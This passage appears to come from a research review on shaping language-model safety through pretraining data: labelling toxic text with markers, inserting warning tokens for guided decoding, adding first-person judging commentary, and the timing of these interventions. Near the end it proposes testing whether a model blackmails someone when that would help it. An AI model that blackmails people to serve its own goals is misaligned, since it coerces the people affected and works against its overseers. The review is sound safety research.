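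Suppose 10 out of every 100 sentences about some group of people are insults. A model that reads them without labels will write insults about 10 per cent of the time. If every sentence is correctly marked "good" or "bad", the model learns to write no insults after the "good" marker and only insults after the "bad" one. If the labelling program misses 2 of the 10 insults, the "good" pile contains 92 sentences, including 2 insults, and the model writes insults about 2 per cent of the time after the "good" marker. A filter that made the same mistakes would leave the same 92 sentences, but with labelling the model also learns from the 8 insults that the program caught. A model that reads only acceptable text is like Gold's learner, which never sees an example from outside the set.

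Korbak and colleagues worked with models of about 100 million parameters. Their labelled models were less toxic than models that had learned people's preferences only after pretraining, according to a later study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues tested two other ways of labelling each text, with a toxicity score or with a short description. These lowered toxicity on ToxiGen from 41.4 to between 19 and 22, but barely helped on the second set of prompts.

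Maini and colleagues added a warning marker at random points in harmful text. When the finished model writes, a search program compares several continuations at each step and drops the half to which the model assigns the highest probability of leading to the marker. After the mathematics training, a model that had seen the markers in pretraining answered about 8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with about 30 per cent for one that had seen them only in later training. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the 8 per cent result also reflects the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons in the full package.

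Sam and colleagues introduced the rewrites, refusals and markers at the start of pretraining, 20 or 60 per cent of the way through, or never. Until then, their models trained only on safe text. Before any chat training, the model trained on safe text throughout was the least safe when it generated text in the ordinary way.

Introducing the markers at the start of training produced the clearest internal separation between harmful and safe text. But in ordinary writing, the safest models, both before and after chat training, were those first given the material after 20 or 60 per cent of training. The early start was best only when the search program used the markers to reject continuations. So the model that most clearly separates harmful from safe text internally may not be the safest if nothing uses that separation.

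The most ambitious form of labelling adds an opinion about the text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about 10 per cent of the training documents, covering all the harmful ones and an equal amount of harmless text. Another model wrote the comments in the first person, as an assistant judging each passage by a written set of principles. Later chat training taught the pretrained model to answer in the same voice.

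At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, models trained on these comments gave harmful answers in response to fewer extraction attempts than either an ordinary model or one that was not trained to predict harmful documents. The benefits shrank when the chat training used a different voice. None of the five main versions was trained on the comments with the harmful documents removed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the model needed the documents or only the judgements.

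### Which disagreements are real

Some of the conflict disappears when we compare the same kind of harm at the same stage of training. Removing facts about viruses and adding insults from 4chan can both be sensible, because a developer wants the model to lack the facts but to recognise the insults. Bad text can also make a model worse before further training but better after it, as happened with both toxicity and stories about AI, so a developer who releases a model straight after pretraining gets only the harm.

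It is still unclear whether raw toxic text helps a model that has already read good explanations of what abuse is. Li and colleagues added the raw text, while Maini and colleagues replaced it with explanations, and each approach beat its own baseline. To settle this, researchers could train four models and give them all the same later training: one with raw toxic text, one with explanations, one with both and one with neither. If the model given only explanations behaved as well as those given raw text, and had as clear an internal concept of toxicity, there would be little reason to include the raw text.

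Researchers also disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of good stories by adding them in the last tenth of pretraining, or even the last hundredth. Minder and colleagues found that late comments were enough to protect against attempts to extract harmful answers, but that improving the model's choices in moral dilemmas required comments from the start. The two groups used different texts and different questions, so resolving the disagreement would require adding both kinds of text to the same model, early and late, and testing it with both sets of questions.

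None of these experiments directly tests whether a model must have read about harm to avoid it. Filters miss some harmful text, and even the models that read only the safest text later saw harmful requests during chat training. A better test would remove one kind of harm from every stage of training. Researchers could, for example, delete every description of blackmail but keep text about theft, threats and privacy, then see whether the model blackmails anyone when doing so would help it. If it doesn't, but a second model trained without the text on related harms does, that would be good evidence that a model can avoid a harm it has never read about by generalising from others.

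Such experiments take a lot of computing. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so training four versions three times each would take about 240,000 hours. Smaller models would take less time, but results from them might be wrong. When Minder and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the text, early comments beat late ones by only about 4 percentage points on the moral dilemmas, compared with 19 points in the larger model.
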